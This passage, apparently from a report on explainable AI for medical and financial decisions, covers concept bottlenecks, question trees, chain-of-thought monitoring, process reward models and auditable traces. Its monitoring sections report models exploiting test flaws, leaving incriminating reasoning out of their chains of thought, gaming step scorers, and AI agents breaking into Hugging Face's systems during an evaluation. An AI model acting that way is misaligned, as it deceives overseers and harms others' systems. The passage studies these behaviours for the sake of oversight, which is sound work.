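Rudin's argument depends on outcomes being noisy, and she classes vision and language as problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She writes that extremely complex neural networks dominate these fields. Her theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a short, readable model could process a doctor's letter.

The referral decision combines both kinds of problem. The first is to determine whether the letter reports five weeks of hoarseness, which has one right answer but requires a model that can handle every way a doctor might phrase it. The second is to judge whether a hoarse woman of 58 has cancer, which remains uncertain even when all the recorded facts are known. Rudin's argument supports using a short rule for the second problem, such as the existing published guideline.

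For images, she points to prototype networks. During training, such a network stores parts of the training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new bird by adding up how closely the bird's parts resemble the stored ones. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. People can read the sum, but a deep network still computes the resemblances, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads but not which feature made them similar.

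Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that many fields no longer have a choice between a readable model and a black box, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. A readable model cannot do the whole task in these fields, but it can still do part of it.

### Concept bottlenecks

The concept bottleneck is the best-developed way to divide a model's work. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a model with two parts. The first part, g, maps the input x to scores for named concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second part, f, computes the decision from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example needs the correct decision y and the correct value of every concept.

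*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the parts. Developers can train each separately, with f learning from the true concept values. They can train g first and then train f on its scores. Or they can train both at once by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_decision(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concepts(g(x), c)

The first term penalises wrong decisions and the second penalises wrong concepts. A larger λ holds the model more firmly to the experts' concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) sets λ to 1 for knee x-rays and to 0.01 for birds.

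Koh and colleagues had tested the design on the same two tasks. One was grading arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 records with knee x-rays, and the other was identifying birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour. They report accuracy competitive with that of standard models. They also stress that a person can correct a concept and have the second part recompute the decision.

For the referral letter, the concepts would be the guideline's criteria. Suppose that the second part adds the three scores and marks the letter urgent if the total exceeds 2.5 (all numbers here are invented):

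| Concept | Score from the letter | After the reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is over 45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hoarse for more than three weeks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nothing else explains it | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Total | 2.13 | 2.93 |
| Mark | routine | urgent |

The reviewer can see at once that the third score is responsible. She checks the letter, finds that the cold cleared up within a week, and changes the score to 1. The mark changes to urgent, and the record shows that her correction caused the change, but not why the score was 0.20 in the first place. The model may have misjudged the cold, or the heading "Routine referral" may have lowered the score. A bottleneck does not show how the model arrives at its concept scores.

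### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the hospital trained both parts together on past decisions, and its staff had usually followed the heading. The heading then helps predict the decision, but it is not among the concepts. Training could lead the model to lower the score for "over 45" from 0.98 to 0.60 whenever the heading appears. With scores of 0.95 and 0.90 for the other concepts, the total falls from 2.83 to 2.45, and the letter becomes routine. The reviewer sees that the system scored a 58-year-old woman as probably over 45, which looks harmless.

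*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's score for a concept, Ĉᵢ, reveals more about the decision, Y, than the concept's true value, Cᵢ, does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict "male". Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests may miss it.

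Hidden information can, however, make corrections useless, because a decision step that has learned to rely on it no longer responds properly when a concept is corrected to its true value. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard concept bottlenecks classified one dataset accurately, but that correcting their concepts did not help.

One remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no before the decision, which leaves less room for extra information. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), this reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Another remedy is to train the parts separately, so that the decision step is trained only on true values and cannot learn a hidden code.

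Researchers can also measure leakage, but a low score may be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each in a single training run. The original bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the decision, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor who looked only at leakage would prefer ECBM, the only one of the four designs whose concepts do not determine the decision.

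Strict bottlenecks can lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, so some designs also pass part of the raw input to the decision step. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this bypass and relying on the concepts alone can substantially reduce accuracy. For the hospital, such a loss might be a useful warning. If its system predicted past decisions much less accurately from the guideline's criteria alone, either the criteria would be missing something medically important or the staff would have been following something else, such as the heading.

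### A concept layer in a language model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). To avoid paying experts to label concepts, they asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each category, which produced 208 to 476 per dataset. A separate program then scored how similar each text was to each concept. They trained a layer of artificial neurons to reproduce these scores, set negative values to zero, and predicted the category from a weighted sum of the rest. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at or near zero, so that a reader would have fewer concepts to consider.

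They compared the concept model with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, which had ordinary training on the same four tasks. The concept model was at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate, and slightly more accurate on two tasks. They also report that a version that generates text matches ordinary models.

The classification results depend on a step called automatic concept correction. Before training, this step sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different category from the text's true label. A negative film review that praises the acting would get a zero for every concept on the positive list, including any about good acting. Without this step, accuracy was one to five points below that of the ordinary model. The correction may remove mistakes in the automatic scores, but it also adds information about the true label to them. Neurons named after individual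 concepts could therefore learn to detect the category instead, which would be another form of leakage.

Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking people whether each neuron's name suited the texts that activated it most, and which of two models gave the better explanation. The first question reasonably checks the labels. The second is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can only report whether an explanation convinces them. Each neuron's contribution to the sum is exact by design, so the doubt is about what the neurons mean.

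### A tree of questions

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree in *ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree). An ordinary decision tree compares a number with a threshold at each branching point. In ACT, a language model instead answers a yes-or-no question about the text, and the answer determines which question comes next. The last branch gives the category most common among the training examples that ended up there.

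The system finds the questions by trial and revision. It starts with one that gives no hint of the task, "Does this example belong to the positive class?" A language model answers it for every training example. The system measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, using Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of category k in a group. The impurity is 0 if a group contains only one category and 0.5 if it is an even mix of two. The language model compares the examples it got right with those it got wrong and proposes a revised question. After up to 20 rounds, the system keeps the question that produced the least mixed groups.

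In one run on descriptions of patients with either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis, the tree's second question was about severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever, and the third was only about coughing up blood. Impurity fell from 0.495 to 0.470 and then to 0.468, so a single question separated the patients poorly. It took several questions to reach a decision, about three on average.

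The table compares both systems with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, which has no readable steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers. For ACT, they are averages over four small language models, with the best result in brackets.

| System | Task | Readable model | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Film reviews (SST2) | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| | Yelp reviews | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| | News topics | 94.5 | 95.1 |
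| | DBpedia topics | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Grari and colleagues | Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 72.8 (82.3) | 89.8 |
| | Spam | 99.0 (99.5) | 99.3 |
| | Attempts to bypass safety rules | 93.4 (98.8) | 99.6 |
| | Bank customers who leave | 65.2 (68.7) | 72.3 |
| | Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.1 (96.3) | 92.7 |

ACT is competitive with strong opaque models on spam and film reviews, as Grari and colleagues claim, but on the one medical task it trailed RoBERTa by 17 points on average and by more than 7 at best. Even a small tree that split on the presence of single words reached 78.8%, though some of its questions were about words such as "our" and "any" and made little sense to a reader. A simple concept bottleneck, in which a language model tagged each text with concepts and a small tree decided, reached only 64.7%.

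The tree did not make the language models less accurate. With a chain of thought and no tree, the same four models averaged 62.3% on the medical task. This comparison gives ACT an advantage, because it learned from 600 labelled cases while the chain-of-thought prompt used none. Larger models in the GPT-4.1 family were more accurate, so stronger models may narrow the gap with RoBERTa.

The tree lets a patient dispute each answer, such as a "yes" to the question of whether another cause still explains her hoarseness. But that answer is as opaque as any other output of a language model, and the heading might have influenced it. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can still be inconsistent or invented.

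### Bayesian networks and checkpoints

Two proposals from 2026 would give the readable part more to do. Neither has been tested in the papers that propose it.

Leonelli would put a Bayesian network between the language model and the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Experts or legal authorities would draw the network in advance from the rules that govern the decision. The language model would only propose values for the variables, and the network would calculate the result.

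In his hypothetical example, someone applies for a state benefit. The language model reads the file and finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed, but also a weak sign of regular income. Because these conflict, the network has the model check bank statements and contracts. The model then finds no income, and the network calculates an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible. The record shows a probability for each legal condition, such as 0.88 for a sufficient history of contributions, and the applicant can contest any of them. A concept bottleneck would not normally detect such a conflict, because its decision step uses the scores without checking them.

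Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has a reliable general method for translating free text into the network's variables or for converting a language model's confidence into probabilities the network can use. Even a well-designed network will produce wrong results if the model consistently overlooks the relevant passages, and experts may encode the rules wrongly. He also warns that people may trust the network's orderly record more than a bare answer from a language model, which makes any errors in the network more serious, although people can at least inspect the network and correct it.

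*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that a single layer of concepts is not enough for a task with many steps, because it shows the computation at only one point. Yang proposes several checkpoints inside the model, each holding a value that people understand and that later steps depend on, so that changing the value changes the result. In his example, a company can inspect and correct the amount of a customer's refund before the system pays it. He would leave the rest of the model opaque, because forcing every internal component to have one clear meaning would greatly reduce the number of concepts the model could represent.

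Models that are interpretable by design already exist for narrow tasks. NLProlog, for instance, builds a proof from readable logical steps but uses a neural network to judge whether two terms are similar enough to match. Yang lists the obstacles to building such models at the scale of a language model. The main one is the lack of a symbolic vocabulary that covers everything a language model can discuss. Cyc, a project to build such a vocabulary by hand, began in the 1980s and never matched that range.

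The hospital's guideline supplies three criteria, so the hospital does not need a universal vocabulary. A language model could extract the patient's age, the duration of her hoarseness and any other cause, each with the sentence that supports it, and a few lines of ordinary code could then apply the guideline. Staff could check the extraction against their own reading of a few hundred letters. They could also delete the heading from each letter and see whether the extracted facts changed.

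## The case for reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models already write a chain of thought, so a hospital can read it without building a new model or listing its concepts in advance. Supporters argue that models need this text to solve hard tasks, that it is in ordinary language, and that other models can check large amounts of it. Their case is strong for catching mistakes and misconduct, but weaker for a short task such as the referral decision, which a model may be able to complete without writing out any reasoning. A hospital also may not get to see the full text.

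### Why a model might need the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, bases its case mainly on the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer computes each token by passing information in one direction through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. When a task needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, some intermediate results therefore have to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

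People might still be unable to understand a model's written reasoning, since the model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models rarely do this, because they learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do. The researchers claim only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and accept that a model could leave out the incriminating part.

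Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't strictly need. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or stated that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Such admissions can survive training because developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not for how its chain of thought looks. This partly answers the argument by Agarwal and colleagues that training makes a model's explanations plausible by default. Their argument applies more directly to an ordinary chat model asked to think step by step, because training rewards its reasoning, like the rest of its output, for looking helpful.

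For the referral letter, the hospital would be relying on this tendency, because a large model could probably make the guideline's three comparisons without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong. The reviewer would find the fault if the chain mentioned the heading "Routine referral", but the heading might have decided the result even if the chain didn't mention it. The argument from necessity applies better to harder cases, such as a patient with decades of records and a dozen interacting drugs.

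### What automated monitors catch

Nobody at a busy hospital could read every chain of thought, so supporters propose a monitor, an automated system that reads the text and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well such monitoring works. Some change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

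The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every true case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. But monitors did very poorly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI mostly tested its own models on constructed tasks and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

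OpenAI's researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, while it still had access to its earlier reasoning. In preliminary results, monitors improved more when they could read the new chain of thought than when they saw only the model's reply. The hospital could similarly ask whether the heading affected the mark. If the results hold, a reviewer will learn more by reading the reasoning behind the reply than from the reply alone.

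A recent incident gives the case some support outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity. This is the company's own judgement after the event.

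### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because ordinary decisions by developers could destroy it. If developers greatly extend training that rewards only final answers, the chain of thought may drift away from readable English. If they reward the chain of thought for looking safe or well argued, it may reflect less of how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding attractive final answers could indirectly have a similar effect, because the same parameters help produce both the answers and the chain of thought. New designs may also allow latent reasoning, multi-step computation that a model never writes as text.

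They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and take them into account when deciding how to train and deploy it. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if further training made its reasoning harder to monitor. However, their recommendation allows for a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

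The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, turns similar advice into four norms:

- develop standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results
- prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice"
- prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of inference, until other methods offer similar insight
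- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs

The second and third norms apply only if all else is equal, and according to the brief, other considerations may override several of its recommendations. A developer could therefore follow the brief and still release a model that is harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model.

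The brief also leaves out a recommendation that developers publish raw chains of thought, because publication would put them under pressure to tidy up the text. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger and make no recommendation either way. Both documents are mainly about catching dangerous behaviour, which an automated monitor inside the company can do without anyone else seeing the text. The hoarse patient, however, needs a reason that she can dispute. Giving hospitals confidential access would probably create less pressure than publication, but the developer would still have a motive to make the text presentable if it might end up in a lawsuit.

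### How process supervision scores steps

A monitor can look for misconduct, but a hospital mostly needs to find ordinary mistakes. Process supervision, which is training that rewards each reasoning step and not only the final answer, produced a tool for this. It works as follows:

1. A model writes many solutions to known problems, divided into steps.
2. People, or other models, label the steps as right or wrong.
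3. Developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict those labels.
4. The process reward model reads a new solution and gives each step a probability of being correct.
5. A formula combines these probabilities into one score for the whole solution.

Developers can use the score to reward the first model during training or to choose the best of several solutions. A hospital could use it to flag doubtful steps for a reviewer.

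The usual formula multiplies the step scores, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If a chain has ten steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole chain has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, provided that the errors are independent. In practice they often are not, because a model that misreads the date of a cold may repeat the mistake in every later step. The main alternative takes the lowest step score. The two formulas can rank the same chains differently, as this invented example shows:

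| Chain | Step scores | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Short | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the step scores penalizes long chains. Taking the lowest score ignores length and points a reviewer to one particular step. *MAPLE* (2026) uses the lowest score for medical reasoning, on the grounds that a single incorrect step may invalidate the conclusion.

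### Two experiments on mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of these two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a language model on primary-school math problems, rewarding some versions for correct answers and teaching others from correct steps. To train one process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

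When a reward model chose among their attempts, both approaches gave wrong answers at similar rates, 16.6% with feedback on answers and 14.8% for models that imitated human solutions. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct answer, the best model trained directly on answers alone made a mistake in its reasoning 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on step scores. These figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% and 7.1% if one rater is enough.

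Uesato and colleagues also let their best system decline to answer 30% of the questions, which cut its rate of wrong answers from 12.7% to 2.7%. A hospital could similarly leave the most doubtful letters to its nurses.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. They had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions per problem and measured how often each kind of reward model picked a correct one. The process reward model, which was trained on the step labels, did so for 78.2% of the problems. When choosing from 100 solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better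 results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that this safer method improved performance instead of reducing it, though they did not know whether that would hold outside mathematics. They used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The reward model that produced the scores could also miss errors. In one problem about exchanging coloured balls, a solution counted five ways to swap matching colours but overlooked that one person would have two balls of that colour to choose from. The reward model accepted this step, which looked reasonable.

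### Checking medical steps

Medical steps are harder to score because a sentence can be true in general but wrong for the patient. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for this built from 6,500 medical questions. Each question comes with one correct chain of reasoning and one into which language models inserted errors, such as an altered number or a missing safety check. 86 physicians reviewed the material. In one example, the chain contains an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

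Each checker's score was the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 86.6%. Physician review of the training data raised the share of errors the small model found by 6.55 percentage points and cut its false alarms on correct reasoning chains from 5.6% to 2.1%.

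The small model had an advantage because its training errors came from the same procedure as the test errors. It still failed to detect nearly half of the missing prerequisite steps and about a third of the missing safety checks. A checker can compare a false statement with the patient's record, but detecting an omission requires knowledge of what should have been there. Even the physicians agreed on only 84.7% of steps in a sample they labelled independently.

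Other recent work gives checkers more to base their verdicts on. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable medical checks need authoritative clinical evidence. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards each step according to rules from evidence-based medicine, such as that the model should properly appraise the studies it finds. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one type of scorer to write a rationale before each verdict. A reviewer can use the rationale to understand a flag, but it is also generated text and may not reflect how the scorer reached its verdict.

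Models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better, according to *VeriGate* (2026). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is itself an opaque, learned model, and proposes checking steps with ordinary code where possible. Code could confirm that the words "five weeks" occur in the letter and that five is more than three, but not that a cold explains the hoarseness.

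In the hoarse patient's case, a good checker should flag the sentence that attributes her hoarseness to a cold, because the letter says the cold cleared up within a week. It would be much less likely to detect that the chain omits the heading. Process reward models assess whether the written steps are correct, and the steps can be correct even when the decision was made for another reason.

### What a hospital or bank would need

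The first requirement is that the hospital's contract with the vendor gives it access to the chain of thought for every letter, in a form that its staff and software can read.

The hospital also has to keep the model's written reasoning, because the model may write something different if it processes the same letter again months later for a complaint. The hospital should store the reasoning with its other records of the decision and protect it like any other medical record. A bank would need to do the same for a loan application.

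An automated checker could read every chain of thought, while staff read those it flagged and a random sample of the rest to find problems the checker missed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that adds an inexpensive check. Any capable language model can use it to rate legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The hospital could track both ratings and investigate if they fell after an update.

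False alarms become more likely as chains get longer. If a checker wrongly flagged 2% of correct steps, each independently, it would flag at least one step in about 18% of correct ten-step chains. Nurses who kept finding nothing wrong might start to dismiss the flags.

Finally, the hospital needs a rule for what to do when a step looks wrong. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe stopping a model's default action when its reasoning expresses a concerning intention. Korbak and colleagues suggest blocking a flagged output, replacing it with a safer action or reviewing it in more depth. For the referral system, a sensible rule would be to hold any "routine" mark with a flagged step until a nurse has read the letter. Flagged "urgent" marks would proceed, since a needless early appointment does less harm than a missed cancer. A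 bank could hold a refusal while an employee checks the disputed figure. Both the hospital and the bank should record the correction and look for the same error in other recent cases.

A hospital should be wary of rerunning the model until a chain of thought passes the checker. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when another attempt takes little time or compute. But keeping the first chain that passes would favour text that looks right to the checker, whether or not the decision is better.

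### What vendors reveal

A vendor can supply the reasoning as raw text, as a summary, or as an encrypted block that the customer's software sends back with the next request but cannot read. Only raw text allows the review described above. A summary might leave out the one sentence about the heading. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a block since the vendor produced it, but it doesn't show the hospital what reasoning the block contains.

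Access to the written reasoning varies between models. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in December 2025, it used three that gave access to the full chain of thought: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. All three are now old for the field, so a hospital should get the terms of access for its chosen model in writing, including what happens when the vendor replaces the model.

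Davies and Bearman say developers withhold raw reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. But several developers have shared raw chains of thought from internal models, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access where this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective.

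Davies and Bearman chose five disclosures from 21 candidates and checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies received the same ratings:

| Disclosure | What the developer would provide | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, rated by a language model calibrated against people | Partial |
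| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitoring system | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

They conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. Their own ratings give this limited support, since only uplift received a full mark. The companies also use different tests, so their scores are hard to compare, and outsiders often cannot reproduce them. The choice of disclosures also involved judgement, with one author scoring the candidates and another reviewing the scores.

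For Davies and Bearman, qualified outsiders include governments, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations and evaluators who work inside the companies. They do not mention hospitals or banks. Published scores could still help a hospital choose between models, but most of the proposed tests concern harmful behaviour by advanced systems. A good result would not show that a model reads referral letters correctly.

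## The case for recording the steps a system carries out

A hospital that cannot see a model's raw reasoning can still record what its own software does. Whenever the system searches the guideline or compares two numbers, ordinary code can log the request and the result. Supporters trust this log more than the model's explanation of its reasoning, because the log records steps that actually took place. It is strong evidence of what the system looked up and calculated, but weaker evidence of why it gave its answer, because a language model usually still chooses the steps and interprets the results.

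### Narrated and constructive traces

*Correct but Incomplete* (Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie) distinguishes narrated traces from constructive ones. A narrated trace, such as a chain of thought, is the model's own description of its reasoning. A constructive trace records what the system did, including its tool calls (requests to other software). The referral system's chain of thought may contain the words "I checked the guideline" even if the model checked nothing. A log entry containing a search for "hoarseness", the time and the passage returned is evidence that the search took place.

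Richards and colleagues found that models often left a decisive hint out of their written reasoning. They argue that constructive traces provide a "lower bound on faithfulness". If a log lists four steps, the system carried out at least those four, though it may also have done things that nobody recorded. A chain of thought doesn't guarantee this, because the model could write four steps without carrying out any of them.

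This bound is lower than it may sound, because a step can take place without affecting the answer. For example, a model can retrieve the right passage but ignore it and answer from memory, and the log will accurately show a search that made no difference. Richards and colleagues accept that errors and omissions remain possible. They argue for the bound but did not test it, as their experiment covered only chains of thought. The guarantee is stronger when the system cannot produce its answer without the step, such as when a few lines of code calculate the mark from the patient's age and the duration of her hoarseness.

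Constructive traces might also make audits cheaper by letting experts judge a system from a few cases. Examiners judge students this way from worked problems, which is reasonable only if the students used the working they wrote down to reach their answers. Experts could compare a system's recorded steps with those a competent person would take, but they would need reference solutions written by people, which are scarce. Richards and colleagues note that one existing test, WorFBench, uses solutions generated by language models, and that another, FanOutQA, has human solutions for only one type of question.

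### Reasoning written like code

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, made written reasoning easier to check. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason in a form that resembles Python code. Each step has a name from a short list for the task, followed by its inputs and outputs. For the referral letter, a step might read `evaluate_rule("more than three weeks", "five weeks") → true`. The model writes both the step and its result without running any code, so the trace is still narrated, but its regular form lets ordinary software search it for faults.

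The model was first trained to imitate traces written by two versions of Claude Sonnet, then trained on mathematics and medical problems with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The main test was a corrected version of MedCalcBench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. Some scores come from a formula and others from a list of rules, each of which may add points.

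A structured audit is a check that a person writes for one task. For example, it can count the rules that the model listed at the start and the steps in which it evaluated a rule. If the numbers differ, the model probably skipped one. Leng and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers whose traces passed and failed each audit:

| Task | What the audit checks | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
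|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One data-extraction step for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Correct sum of the points | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Exact arithmetic | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rules task, answers that failed an audit were about half as likely to be right as those that passed. But more than half of the answers that passed were wrong, so a pass gives little assurance. On the formulas task, almost half of the traces failed the arithmetic audit, but failing did not predict a wrong answer. The audit required exact equality, whereas the test accepted answers within a small margin.

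A typicality audit identifies unusual traces without hand-written rules. It keeps only the names of the steps, in order, and estimates how probable that sequence is for the task. The simplest version gives each step name a probability based on how often it occurs and multiplies these together. Other versions account for runs of two or three steps. When cases from the rules task were ranked by typicality using the simplest version, the model was right in 32% of the least typical third and 57% of the most typical third.

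This method assumes that typical reasoning is usually sound. When Leng and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the same format, its more typical traces on the rules task were right less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that a model with a high error rate may make mistakes even when it reasons in its usual way. They also gave the small model extra attempts at cases with atypical traces, but this did not significantly improve on a single attempt. For now, the audits are more useful for flagging answers than for repairing them.

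The format itself did not reduce accuracy in these tests. A version of the model with comparable training on ordinary chains of thought scored 38.4% on rules and 75.9% on formulas, while the semi-structured version scored 43.2% and 83.6%. On four other medical and biological tests, the two versions averaged 64.6% and 64.8%, respectively.

Structured audits are good at finding omissions, which the process reward models described earlier often miss. A hospital could require one evaluation step for each of the guideline's three criteria and hold any letter whose trace lacked a step. This would not catch the error in the hoarse patient's case, because the model evaluated all three criteria but got the third one wrong.

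### Steps that see only their own inputs

In a system that calls a language model many times, text from earlier steps accumulates in the model's input. If the seventh step goes wrong, an auditor may be unable to tell what input the model received. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing plans in which each step receives only the inputs that the plan assigns to it. The system stores every intermediate result and gives each step an address, such as 1.3.2. The plan also separates steps where a language model makes a judgement from those where code moves or combines data, so the auditor knows where to expect a model's mistakes. Doctors or lawyers can read a plain-English version before the plan runs.

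A referral plan could begin with code that removes the heading from the letter. A language model would then extract the patient's age, the duration of her hoarseness and any other cause, and a final step would decide from those three values. The heading could not influence the mark, because only the first step would receive it. Isolation limits what could have influenced each step, whereas Richards and colleagues' lower bound establishes the least that a system did.

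However, someone has to know in advance that the heading is a problem. If the extraction step still received it, the heading could affect what the model wrote under "any other cause" and so influence the decision, much as information leaks through a concept bottleneck. Isolation also doesn't address habits the model learned in training.

The evidence for NormCode is thin. In one demonstration, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake, but generated Python code did the sums. In the other, a plan of about 50 steps ran NormCode's own compiler, the program that turns instructions into executable plans. Guan and colleagues, who all list the company Psylens.AI as an affiliation, have not yet compared NormCode with other frameworks. They acknowledge that the compiler checks a plan's structure but cannot check whether the plan will achieve its purpose. A plan also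 needs about 30 lines for a job that might take 10 in Python, and the overhead makes NormCode unsuitable for real-time use.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Many medical and legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model together with the question. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a version that records where each claim came from.

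They illustrate it with a doctor who asks how much fluid to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system translates "low blood pressure" into the standard term "hypotension" and searches a curated library, where every document is labelled with its date, version and strength of evidence. It finds the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guideline and recommends 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. The answer cites the numbered recommendation and warns that the supporting evidence is of low quality, although the recommendation itself is strong. Before the doctor sees the answer, a second AI component, called a critic, checks that the cited passage supports the recommendation.

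The log entry contains the time, the user, the session, the question, the patient data used, the documents retrieved, an "inference chain" and an identifier for the answer. The system stores the patient data as hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. A hash can be used to detect later changes to the data, but nobody can read the data from it, so the hospital has to keep the originals elsewhere. A hash of the whole entry goes into a ledger shared by authorised institutions, so that tampering with the entry can be detected.

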